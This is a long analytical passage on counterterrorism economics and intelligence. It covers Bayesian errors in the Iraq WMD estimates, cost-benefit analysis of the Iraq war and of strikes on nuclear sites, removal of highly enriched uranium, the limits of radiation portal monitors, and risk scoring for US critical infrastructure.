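The analysts' error with Curveball can be shown with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the weapons exist ÷ chance of the report if they do not).

Suppose, for illustration, that analysts initially see a 10 per cent chance that a country has secret weapons, or odds of 1 to 9. They then receive a report that was three times as likely to appear if the weapons exist as if they do not.

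| Evidence | Odds | Probability of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Three reports that trace to one source | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Any number of reports from a source who would tell the same story either way | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Curveball's hundred reports belong in the last row. They also reached Bush and his advisers in a form that hid their source. The WMD Commission found that a series of articles in the President's Daily Brief, a short intelligence digest the president receives each morning, seemed to confirm one another even when they all relied on the same source.

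The same rule applies to denials and failed searches. Iraq would have denied that the tubes were for nuclear use whether or not they were, so its denial should not have changed the estimate. But a failed search should lower the probability that weapons exist. If inspectors would find existing weapons half the time, finding none should reduce a 25 per cent probability to about 14 per cent. Instead, analysts took failed searches as proof that Iraq was good at hiding weapons, so no search result could have changed their minds.

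The National Intelligence University notes that U.S. intelligence agencies expressed "high confidence" in their judgment about Iraq's biological weapons and "moderate confidence" in their judgment about its nuclear program without defining either phrase. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to have their analyses checked for whether they express uncertainty properly.

### When acting is worth the cost

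Even a correct probability does not settle whether to act. A simple rule is to act if

p × L > C,

where p is the chance of an attack, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of preventing it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that a nuclear explosion in the port of Long Beach, California, would cost the world more than $3 trillion, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. At a 1 per cent chance, the rule justifies spending up to $30 billion to prevent it. Cheney's reported version treats p as 1, which justifies spending up to $3 trillion. It also makes better intelligence pointless, because a 1 per cent chance and a 90 per cent chance lead to the same decision. The Soufan Center, a security research group, objects that such thinking drains time and money from working out how likely each threat is.

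The simple rule assumes that action always works and makes no new enemies. Without those assumptions, it becomes

p × s × L > C + B,

where s is the chance that the action prevents the attack, and B is the expected loss from attacks that the action provokes. Suppose that a dictator with secret weapons would allow a nuclear attack on an American port one time in ten. The table shows the most that preventing it would be worth. Apart from the $3 trillion loss, all the figures are invented.

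| Assumption | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| Three reports treated as independent (75% × 10% × $3 trillion) | $225 billion |
| The reports come from one source (25% × 10% × $3 trillion) | $75 billion |
| Action also works only half the time | $37.5 billion |
| Action also creates a 1% chance of another such attack | $7.5 billion |

If the action raised the chance of another attack by more than 1.25 percentage points, it would do more harm than good even if it were free. The $3 trillion loss doesn't include deaths, but a loss ten times larger would raise the last figure only to $75 billion.

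The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. In March 2003 Bush could have given the inspectors several more months, which would have done little harm and might have shown that the weapons did not exist. Waiting is a bad choice only if the attack may come before the information does, and none of the inquiries found that Iraq was about to attack.

### The cost of the war

The war cost far more than any figure in that table. The Congressional Research Service counted about $815 billion in American war spending on Iraq up to 2014. In 2023 the political scientist Neta Crawford, of the Costs of War project, estimated that the wars in Iraq and Syria had cost about $1.8 trillion, or about $2.9 trillion including veterans' care up to 2050. Even at the lowest of these figures, an invasion that was certain to work and provoked nobody would have been worth its cost only if the chance of a $3 trillion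 attack was at least about 27 per cent.

By the time British combat forces left in 2009, the war had killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). Counts of Iraqi deaths vary widely with the method. Iraq Body Count, which relies mostly on press reports and misses unreported deaths, has recorded roughly 200,000 civilian deaths from violence since 2003. A large household survey conducted with the Iraqi health ministry estimated 151,000 violent deaths up to mid-2006. A smaller survey in *The Lancet*, whose methods critics have disputed, estimated about 600,000 over the same period. A 2013 survey estimated nearly half a million deaths above the normal rate by 2011, including deaths from illness and failing hospitals.

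The war also produced the kind of backlash that B stands for. In May 2003 the occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army, which put hundreds of thousands of trained men out of work. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant, built an insurgent group that joined al-Qaeda in 2004 and later became the Islamic State. It captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in June 2014, and still held large areas of Iraq in July 2016, when a car bomb in Baghdad killed 250 people (Fortune, 2016). Without the invasion, the group would probably have had no country to grow in. But American troops and Sunni tribes had nearly destroyed it by 2010, and Syria's civil war and the Iraqi government's mistreatment of Sunnis helped it recover. Chilcot's inquiry rejected Blair's claim that nobody could have foreseen Iraq's troubles after the invasion.

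### What defenders of the war argue

Defenders of the war point out that the intelligence agencies had earlier underestimated Iraq. In November 1990 American analysts thought that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. A government that had just failed to foresee the September 11 attacks had reason to fear another underestimate. The WMD Commission agreed that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq, and noted that several foreign intelligence services shared the suspicion. But it blamed the agencies for letting a reasonable hypothesis become a presumption.

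Containment also had problems. British intelligence judged in November 2000 that Saddam felt little pressure to readmit inspectors, because his income from oil smuggling was rising and more countries were trading with him. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the decision to end his defiance of UN demands that he disarm and give up the means to revive his weapons programmes. Saddam had attacked his neighbours and killed many of his own people, and the invasion removed him from power. Supporters also credit the invasion with Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme in December 2003, although Libya had approached Britain before the invasion began.

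These arguments support firm pressure on Iraq better than they support invading in March 2003. The threat of force had already brought the inspectors back. The case for war depended on the claim that sanctions and inspections would soon collapse, which was plausible but uncertain, and on the occupation going well.

### Strikes on nuclear sites

Bombing a single nuclear site costs far less than an invasion, and some strategists have proposed sabotaging rival AI projects on a similar principle. Israel destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981 and lost no aircraft. Many Israelis still credit the raid with keeping Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

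The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer came to a different conclusion in 2011, after studying Iraqi documents and interviewing Iraqi scientists. She found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made secret production difficult. Iraq's leaders had also not yet fully committed to a bomb. After the raid, Saddam started a secret, much better-funded uranium enrichment programme, which surprised American analysts in 1991. The raid may still have delayed a bomb, because Iraq had to begin again with a different technology. The war with Iran may have been part of the motive for the enrichment programme, since the WMD Commission dates Iraq's formal work on it only to "not long after" that war began in 1980.

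Israel's strike on Syria is the strongest example in favour of bombing. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Bush had declined to bomb it, partly because American intelligence had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, and the Islamic State later captured the area. But Syria had one unfinished reactor that it could not replace without foreign help, so the strike destroyed most of its nuclear programme.

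Iran had far more to lose and much more knowledge to rebuild with. A 2015 agreement had capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent, but President Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018 and Iran later enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. American agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists. Nine days later American bombers struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and Trump declared the programme "obliterated".

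Iran then shut the IAEA's inspectors out of the bombed sites, where they had worked almost daily. By 27 February 2026 the inspectors could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day, two days after a round of talks ended without a deal. Trump said the aim was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb.

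Heavy fighting wound down in April, but negotiations over Iran's nuclear work have made no progress. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it still could not locate either 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent or more than 8 tonnes of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's head has said the 60 per cent stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The day before the report, Trump suggested a deal was unnecessary.

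The strikes destroyed buildings and machines and may have delayed a bomb by years, but they also left the United States and Israel less able to tell whether Iran is building one, and gave Iran a stronger motive to do so. Securing nuclear material by agreement at least lets inspectors count it. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

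## Nuclear material: guarding it at the source or detecting it at borders

After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors lost track of the country's enriched uranium. In dozens of other countries, the United States has instead persuaded governments to hand over such material or guard it better, mainly to keep terrorists from stealing it. It has also installed radiation detectors at its own borders to detect material that is stolen anyway.

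### The scarce ingredient

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which the rare isotope uranium-235 makes up at least 20 per cent, and about 90 per cent in most weapons. Neither exists in nature in noticeable quantities, and both are very difficult to produce (Bunn and Wier, *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*). Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told Canadian parliamentarians that more than 90 per cent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, went into making the material (transcript at openparliament.ca). He considers that task beyond any plausible terrorist group. However, NTI's *Securing The Bomb 2010*, which Bunn wrote, reports that American and other government studies have concluded that a sophisticated group could plausibly build a crude bomb from stolen material.

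The hijackers of September 2001 needed knives, which no government could have kept from them. But a nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which is kept only in particular buildings, most of them known to governments. After a theft, enough material for a bomb could be in any car or warehouse in the world.

Guarding those buildings is target hardening, but unlike a cockpit door, which protects one aircraft, it protects every city the thieves might have bombed. So its benefits spread across countries as widely as those of preemption in Arce and Sandler's game, with little risk of backlash. The country with the weak fence would have to pay for a better one while other countries gained most of the safety, which is a good reason for the United States to offer the money.

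Transference still applies, because thieves can look for the weakest site. Guards also fail in rich countries. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12 in Tennessee, the main American store of HEU, and reached the wall of the storage building. Removing all the material from a site permanently ends the risk of theft there.

### Getting countries to give it up

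The American effort began in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the government spend up to $400 million helping the successor states secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their Soviet warheads to Russia, and American money later paid for fences, alarms and inventories at Russian sites. Under a separate deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from weapons between 1993 and 2013 and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

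Smaller stocks remained at research reactors around the world, many of which had received HEU fuel from the United States or the Soviet Union. The Vinca institute near Belgrade had 48 kilograms of fresh HEU, enough for two weapons according to *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* (Kerr, 2002). Yugoslavia also wanted help with 2.4 tonnes of radioactive spent fuel and with dismantling the reactor. American nonproliferation funds could not lawfully cover that work, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private organisation that Nunn co-chaired, pledged up to $5 million for it (NTI, 2002).

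According to Bleek (2003), workers loaded the fuel onto a canvas-sided lorry, then waited about twelve hours under guard, with orders not to contact their families. The convoy left in the early morning of 22 August 2002. The organisers kept the departure time secret even from the American scientists taking part. An aircraft then took the fuel to Russia. The last 13 kilograms of HEU at Vinca, in spent fuel, were not removed until 2010, when Nunn congratulated the agency responsible in *Statement by Sam Nunn on Removal of All Highly Enriched Uranium*.

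Reactor operators have no reason to hold HEU if their reactors can run on something else. Since 1978 American engineers have developed denser fuels that let many research reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which is not practical for a bomb. More than 100 reactors have converted or closed.

In 2009 President Barack Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and in April 2010 he hosted other leaders at a Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. Three more summits followed, the last in 2016. The summits gave leaders deadlines for having something to announce. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium (HEU), and the last of it left in March 2012, ten years before Russian forces shelled the Kharkiv institute that had held some of it. Japan pledged in 2016 to return the HEU at a Kyoto University facility, and NNSA's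 *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan* reports that it has done so. The four-year goal was not met. Russia, which has the largest stock, had already ended most nuclear security cooperation with the United States when it stayed away from the 2016 summit.

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the removals, counts 28 countries and Taiwan as cleared of highly enriched uranium (HEU) by the last shipment from Uzbekistan in 2015, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*. NNSA says that since 1996 it and its predecessors have removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium. That is enough for nearly 300 bombs by the agency's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms each.

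The material removed is only about 0.4 per cent of the world's stock of roughly 1,800 tonnes. Nuclear-armed states own most of the rest and will not give it up. Weight is also a poor guide to risk. Nearly 700 kilograms came from Britain in what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the largest removal to the United States, but Britain was presumably guarding it well, so the 48 kilograms at Vinca probably mattered more.

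The budget that pays for this work was roughly $2.4 billion in fiscal year 2025. It also pays for much besides removals, such as disposing of surplus American plutonium and detecting smuggling abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy & Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025).

### What a portal monitor detects

In late 2002 the American customs service, now Customs and Border Protection (CBP), began installing radiation portal monitors at ports and border crossings. Each monitor has panels on either side of a traffic lane, made with a plastic that gives off tiny flashes when radiation hits it. Electronics count the flashes as a lorry drives through, and an alarm sounds if the count rises far enough above the natural background.

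*An Examination of the Maritime Nuclear Smuggling Threat and Other Port Security* (Owen, 2016), a senior CBP official's testimony to Congress, describes what officers do after detecting radiation from a vehicle. They direct the vehicle to a separate area, take everybody out and check whether the radiation comes from a medical treatment. If not, an officer goes round the vehicle with a handheld device that identifies the isotope and sends the results to CBP's scientists.

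The monitor registers only radiation that escapes the cargo, which makes uranium hard to detect. Uranium decays very slowly, so it gives off little radiation, and much of that is weak enough for dense material to absorb. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 2009 that the monitors had limited ability to detect material that was more than lightly shielded. X-ray and gamma-ray machines can help because unusually dense objects show up in the images. But CBP made just over 17 million large-scale scans of this kind in fiscal year 2025, according to Sabatino (2026), while more than 120 million containers and vehicles enter the country in a typical year.

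### A thousand alarms a day

The plastic monitors cannot tell one isotope from another, so harmless sources set them off. Ceramics, fertiliser and granite tiles contain natural radioactive material, and some travellers have radioactive drugs in their bodies from medical procedures. Kouzes and Siciliano (2006), in *The Response of Radiation Portal Monitors to Medical Radionuclides at Border Crossings*, calculated that at any time about one American in 2,600 carries a detectable amount of these drugs. More than 300,000 private vehicles enter the United States on a typical day, so even with one person in each, more than 100 drivers a day could set off an alarm.

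Owen's figures allow a rough count of all alarms. From 2002 to May 2016, CBP scanned 1.2 billion vehicles and containers and had 3.9 million alarms:

alarm rate = 3.9 million ÷ 1.2 billion = 0.325 per cent, or about 1 in 308

alarms per year = 0.325 per cent × 120 million = 390,000, or about 1,070 a day.

This agrees with the auditors' figure of hundreds of thousands a year. CBP says it resolved all 3.9 million alarms, and it has never announced finding material for a nuclear bomb this way. Even if one alarm a year came from a bomb, an officer who waved every vehicle through would be right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, which makes it hard to stay alert.

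Software has helped more than new machines. From April 2014 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) adjusted each monitor to the cargo that usually passes through it and made the alarm depend more on the energy of the radiation than on the total amount. Alarms fell by 78 per cent at seaports and 44 per cent at land crossings, according to PNNL's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016). The changes prevented over 230,000 alarms a year and saved 57,000 hours, or about 15 minutes an alarm. Subtracting the 230,000 from the long-run average of 390,000 leaves roughly 160,000 alarms a year, though that average already includes some of the improvement.

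### The covert tests and the failed replacements

In December 2005, GAO's investigators tried to drive radioactive material into the United States at one crossing on the Canadian border and one on the Mexican border. They had bought the material in the name of an invented company. The monitors detected it, and inspectors stopped both vehicles. The investigators then showed a forged shipping document and Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence, and the inspectors let them in without questioning either document, according to Security Systems News' *GAO investigators successfully get radioactive material through U.S. borders*.

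These tests revealed a procedural failure that could be fixed cheaply by having inspectors check each licence with the agency that issued it. The investigators used the kind of source that could go into a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Such sources are usually much easier to detect than uranium, so the tests did not show whether the monitors would detect a nuclear bomb.

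In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began work on a better detector, the *advanced spectroscopic portal*, which would identify the isotope as a vehicle drove through. It planned to buy about 1,400 of them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program* recounts the disputes that followed. In 2006 Congress barred full-scale purchases until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified a "significant increase in operational effectiveness", a phrase it did not define. GAO criticised the 2007 tests because the department had calibrated the machines with the same radiation sources and shielding it used to test them, so the results could overstate how well they worked.

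Later, more rigorous tests still produced mediocre results. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences and GAO found that the new monitors were only marginally better than the existing ones and that their costs outweighed their benefits, according to Defense Daily's *Outside Reviewers See Few Positives in ASP Program*. The department cancelled the programme in 2011 after spending more than $200 million.

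A second attempt has also struggled. In 2016 the department expected new commercial monitors to cut nuisance alarms by up to 99 per cent. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reports that, according to CBP officials, the new monitors produced more nuisance alarms than the old ones when the department tested them. The estimated cost was $255 million to $293 million for 216 monitors, and the completion date had slipped from 2020 to 2024. CBP blamed a requirement to detect threats it thought improbable, but the office buying the monitors denied this.

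The old monitors may last until at least 2030 with good maintenance, but they cannot report their own faults, and their owners have not always known whether they work. The DHS Inspector General's audit *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal* (2022) found that some ports did not require officers to test the monitors, and that CBP had not checked the panels for a known kind of deterioration since 2018.

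### The promise to scan every container

A detector in an American port could find a bomb too late, since the port itself may be the target. In 2007 Congress therefore required that, by July 2012, foreign ports scan every container bound for the United States. *Scanning* here means examining the container with a radiation detector and an imaging machine. CBP already *screens* all containers, assessing the risk of each from shipping documents and intelligence.

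The law let the secretary postpone the deadline two years at a time. Janet Napolitano did so in May 2012, arguing that scanning would slow trade and that many foreign ports lacked the space, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, did so again in 2014 and told Congress that full compliance was "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and not the best use of money, in a letter quoted in The Loadstar's *US port capacity*. The department issued a third waiver in 2016, and later secretaries issued more.

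Two ports, Qasim in Pakistan and Aqaba in Jordan, reached 100 per cent scanning. Owen attributes Aqaba's success partly to low traffic and to the small share of containers transferred between ships, since those containers never pass the scanners at the gate. Scanning at only some ports encourages smugglers to use the others. Even if every port complied, a smuggler could use one of the roughly 17 million small vessels in American waters, most of which do not have to carry tracking equipment.

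### Whether weak layers add up

Michael Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) accepts most of these criticisms of border detection but still defends it. Levi, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote the book partly in response to the emphasis that Bunn and others put on securing material at its source. He argues that no single measure can defeat nuclear terrorism, and that governments should plan for a range of groups, not only the most capable one imaginable. Terrorists have to get past every stage, as William Potter noted in a review for the Arms Control Association, and the same is true of the layers of aviation security.

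With invented numbers, suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of getting the material, a 40 per cent chance of then building a bomb, a 70 per cent chance of getting it to the target and a 90 per cent chance of setting it off. Its overall chance is

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 5.0 per cent.

Halving the chance of theft cuts this risk to 2.5 per cent. Stopping a third of shipments at the border cuts it to 3.4 per cent, and doing both cuts it to 1.7 per cent. A detector that misses two bombs in three is therefore still useful.

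Weak border measures can also help other layers of defence catch smugglers. Avoiding a monitor may take heavier cargo, a longer route or more helpers, each of which gives police and informers another chance to detect the plot. Perry and his colleagues made a similar argument about the West Bank barrier. And a group that has spent years getting enough material for one bomb may not accept a one-in-three chance of losing it, whereas a group sending suicide bombers can try again.

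Bunn's case for guarding material at the source remains stronger on two points. The multiplication treats the steps as independent, but a group able to steal the material and build the bomb is probably better than average at hiding it, so border detectors work worst against the groups most likely to get that far. Border detectors also do nothing about material stolen inside the United States.

Neither man's argument settles how much to spend, because that depends on the size of the threat. In 2006 Bunn published a model, with inputs he called illustrative, that gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, or about 3.4 per cent a year. John Mueller, who also co-wrote the aviation estimates, used the same kind of multiplication in 2008. He listed about 20 obstacles, and a plot with an even chance of passing each would succeed about once in a million attempts. Mueller's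 method gives a lower probability the more steps the analyst divides the plot into, and it assumes the obstacles are independent. Bunn's depends on guesses about how many groups are trying and how often.

This disagreement affects the break-even analysis. The table assumes that a nuclear explosion in an American port would cost $3 trillion. If it cost $1 trillion, each programme would have to cut the risk three times as much to break even.

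| Programme | Cost per year | Cut in the yearly chance of attack needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep and improvement of existing portal monitors, 2018–2020 | $37 million | 1 in 81,000 |
| Detection equipment at US ports of entry, as planned in 2008 | $280 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| All Energy Department nonproliferation work, 2025 | $2.4 billion | 1 in 1,250 |

The first cost comes from the Inspector General's audit and leaves out officers' time. The second is the $3.1 billion estimate in GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, spread over eleven years, which assumed that the department would buy the advanced monitors. If Bunn's estimate of the risk is right, the entire nonproliferation budget pays for itself if it reduces that risk by about a fortieth. If terrorists made ten attempts a year, each with Mueller's odds of success, the yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000, and even the upkeep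 of the monitors would cost more than it saved.

Records of past thefts cannot settle the question. The International Atomic Energy Agency has documented some 18 cases of theft or loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, according to Bunn's *Beyond Crises*. Most of the seized amounts were far too small for a bomb. But in nearly all of these cases the owner had not noticed the material was missing until police found it, so other thefts may remain undiscovered. Nobody knows how many groups gave up because the material was hard to get. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear weapons, but Bunn and Wier found no sign that either had put together the capabilities to build one.

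### Both programmes in 2025 and 2026

Removals continue at a slower pace. *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (Nuclear News, May 2026) reported that a team had removed the last of the reactor's HEU, about 13.5 kilograms, which had sat unused since the reactor shut down in the early 1990s. The Trump administration asked Congress for about $2.3 billion for nuclear nonproliferation in fiscal year 2026, slightly less than the year before.

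NTI grades countries' protection of nuclear material in its Nuclear Security Index. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 22 in 2018, then stopped falling. The 2023 edition found that conditions were getting worse and that several countries were adding to their stocks. It called the countries with the greatest responsibility for preventing nuclear terrorism "derelict in their duty", according to NTI's summary of the 2023 index. Removing a few kilograms from an old reactor does little when a nuclear-armed state is producing hundreds more each year.

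Border spending has shifted towards detecting drugs. CBP's imaging programme has received over $2 billion since 2019, and GAO says its purpose at land crossings is to find illegal drugs and other contraband. Unlike the portal monitors, the scanners may therefore be worth their cost even if nobody ever tries to smuggle a bomb.

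## Protecting critical infrastructure in the United States

Governments keep weapons-usable nuclear material in a limited number of buildings, but ordinary targets for terrorists are far more numerous. In the mid-2000s the United States had more than 167,000 petrol stations, 87,000 food-processing plants and 26,600 federally insured banks. Nobody could guard them all, so the Bush administration tried to work out which sites mattered most.

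A 2001 law defines *critical infrastructure* as systems and assets so vital that losing them would seriously weaken the country's security, economy or public health. In December 2003 President Bush ordered federal agencies to identify and rank such assets and to coordinate their protection against terrorists. He gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a year to write a national plan. The department published the first National Infrastructure Protection Plan in June 2006, eighteen months late.

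The plan divides the economy into sectors, now 16, and a federal agency leads each one. The Treasury is responsible for banks, for example, and the Environmental Protection Agency for drinking water. Companies and officials in each sector sit on councils that share warnings and advice. Taking part is voluntary, and the owners decide how much to spend on protection, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains. DHS also helps pay for security in cities through the Urban Area Security Initiative, which began in 2003 and allocates grants partly by estimated risk. The money goes to the state, which must pass at least 80 per cent of it to the urban area.

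### The risk formula

DHS estimates risk from three quantities. In its simplest form the calculation is

risk = T × V × C,

where T (threat) is the chance that somebody attacks a site in a given year, V (vulnerability) is the chance that the attack succeeds, and C (consequence) is the loss if it does. This is the same expected loss that economists of terrorism use. Here is an example with invented figures:

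| Site | T | V | C | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway station | 10% | 80% | $500 million | $40 million |
| Chemical plant | 1% | 20% | $20 billion | $40 million |

If guards at the station halve its vulnerability, its risk falls to $20 million, and the total for both sites falls from $80 million to $60 million.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in 2008 that T depends on what the defender protects, because of transference. Suppose that one in ten of the people who would have attacked the station switch to the plant. T falls to 9 per cent at the station and rises to 2 per cent at the plant. The risk is then $18 million at the station and $80 million at the plant, so the guards have increased the total risk to $98 million. The guards increase the total risk if more than one in nineteen of the station's attackers switch.

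Guarding the plant has the opposite effect. If guards halve its vulnerability and half of its attackers move to the station, the total falls to $52 million, below the $60 million that the formula gives with T fixed. The plant should clearly be protected first, even though the two sites have the same score. Cox also argued that scores alone cannot guide spending, because they leave out what protection costs and how much risk it removes. His objection about attackers switching targets is weaker where switching is difficult. Somebody who could attack a station with a rifle may not know how to cause a toxic release.

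Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review DHS's methods. Its committee reported in 2010 that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but that multiplying them is inadequate for terrorism because they are not independent. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) reproduces the committee's other main findings. The committee had only "low confidence" in most of DHS's risk analyses, and often had to infer how staff had done the calculations because nobody had written the methods down. It also criticised DHS for giving threats less weight because they were hard to estimate.

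The committee considered the department's models of natural disasters close to the state of the art. There are long records of past hurricanes, and building a sea wall does not change a hurricane's path.

### The National Asset Database

To apply any such formula, DHS needed a list of sites. It began in 2003 with 160 assets that it wanted protected during the invasion of Iraq. Under pressure from Congress, officials expanded the list to 1,849 later that year. They then asked the states for more, and the list grew to 28,368 assets by February 2004 and 77,069 by January 2006.

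The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) reports that the database included Old MacDonald's petting zoo, a bean festival, the Mule Day Parade in Tennessee, a doughnut shop and an unnamed "Beach at End of [a] Street", along with 1,305 casinos and 718 mortuaries. Indiana had 8,591 assets, more than any other state and about 50 per cent more than New York. California listed the San Francisco area's whole rapid transit system as one asset, while New York listed 739 subway stations. Only 11,018 entries were labelled nationally significant.

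The department had given the states little guidance for the first request, and in the second it accepted every asset they submitted. Its officials argued that the critics had mistaken an inventory for a list of priorities. Robert Stephan, the official in charge, compared the database to a phone book and said his staff had drawn about 600 truly critical assets from it. He asked what would happen if al-Qaeda attacked a dozen convenience stores and the government had no idea how many there were. Moteff (2007), in *Critical Infrastructure*, points out that the database was also a poor inventory, with only 127 of 167,000 petrol stations and 140 of an estimated 250,000 defence companies.

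Many members of Congress cared about the database because they thought it determined grants. In 2006 DHS cut New York City's grant by about 40 per cent, to $124 million, and its worksheet listed no national monuments or icons in the city. The department denied that the database drove its decisions. The Inspector General found that grant managers had used it little in 2005, partly because they did not trust it, and more in 2006. He did not find that states had padded their lists to get money.

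Evidence that money shapes such lists comes from the database's successor. In 2007 Congress required a ranked list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the country or a region. The Federal Emergency Management Agency counts a state's entries on that list when it calculates the state's risk for grants. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that states and cities therefore often nominate borderline assets (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2022). Reviewers also found nominations for sites that had closed.

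But the incentive was too weak to persuade most states to take part. Of 56 states and territories, no more than 14 sent updates in any year from 2017 to 2021. The list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, and one federal adviser called the estimates of what their loss would cost "a total guess".

### What the extra spending would have to prevent

Mueller and Stewart report in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014) that federal, state and local spending on domestic counterterrorism rose from about $25 billion a year before September 2001 to about $100 billion a decade later. Of the extra $75 billion, which paid for preemption as well as hardening, $50 billion went to federal homeland security, $15 billion to intelligence and $10 billion to states and cities. Their 2011 book puts the total increase over the decade at more than $1 trillion, but that includes $417 billion in indirect costs, such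 as time passengers lost at checkpoints.

They then applied break-even analysis, as they had to aviation, and assumed that the extra spending halves the risk. The last column gives the number of attacks that would have to occur each year in a country without any security for that spending to break even.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks a year needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
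| London transport bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb in a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |

They doubt that the threat was anywhere near that large. They counted 54 cases in the twelve years after September 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, resulting in 19 deaths. If each case would have caused as much damage as the Boston bombing, and the extra spending had stopped them all, the spending would have saved about $2.25 billion a year.

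One reply is that this record leaves out near-misses and plots that the public never heard of. The car bomb left in Times Square in 2010 failed to explode only because its maker was incompetent. Mueller and Stewart answer that police forces usually publicise their successes. The *Washington Post* reporter Dana Priest asked officials for examples of foiled plots that had been kept secret, but received none. Extra plots of ordinary size would not change the result much, because the shortfall is so large. A single plot on the scale of the September 2001 attacks would change it, and counting known cases cannot rule one out.

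Another reply is that terrorism causes more fear than other dangers do. The $200 billion estimate already includes the business that airlines and hotels lost because people stayed home. A study for DHS proposed valuing a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual figure, but this would add only about $20 billion to the loss and lower the break-even rate from 0.75 attacks a year to 0.68. The government's reaction affects the break-even rate far more. If a repeat of September 2001 led to another war as expensive as those in Iraq and Syria, about $1.8 trillion, the extra security spending would break even at one such attack every 13 years. That assumes another government would also choose to go to war. Mueller and Stewart also note that after 2001 the United States paid for both the security and the wars.

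The estimate may also overstate the rise in spending on counterterrorism alone. Bush's budget request for infrastructure protection grew from $2.6 billion for 2002 to $12.2 billion for 2004. Before September 2001 his budget office classed less than 0.5 per cent of such spending as counterterrorism, but afterwards it classed most of it that way. Some of this money also protects against storms and accidents, a benefit the break-even calculation leaves out.

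### Private owners and chemical plants

A company compares the cost of security with its own expected loss, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose an attack on a chemical plant would cost its owner $500 million and the people around it $9.5 billion, and that spending an extra $2 million a year on security would cut the yearly chance of a successful attack by one in a thousand. The owner would save an expected $500,000 a year, so it has no reason to spend the money, although the owner and the neighbours together would save an expected $10 million a year. A company that could go bankrupt has even less reason to consider the neighbours' losses, because it would never pay for all the damage.

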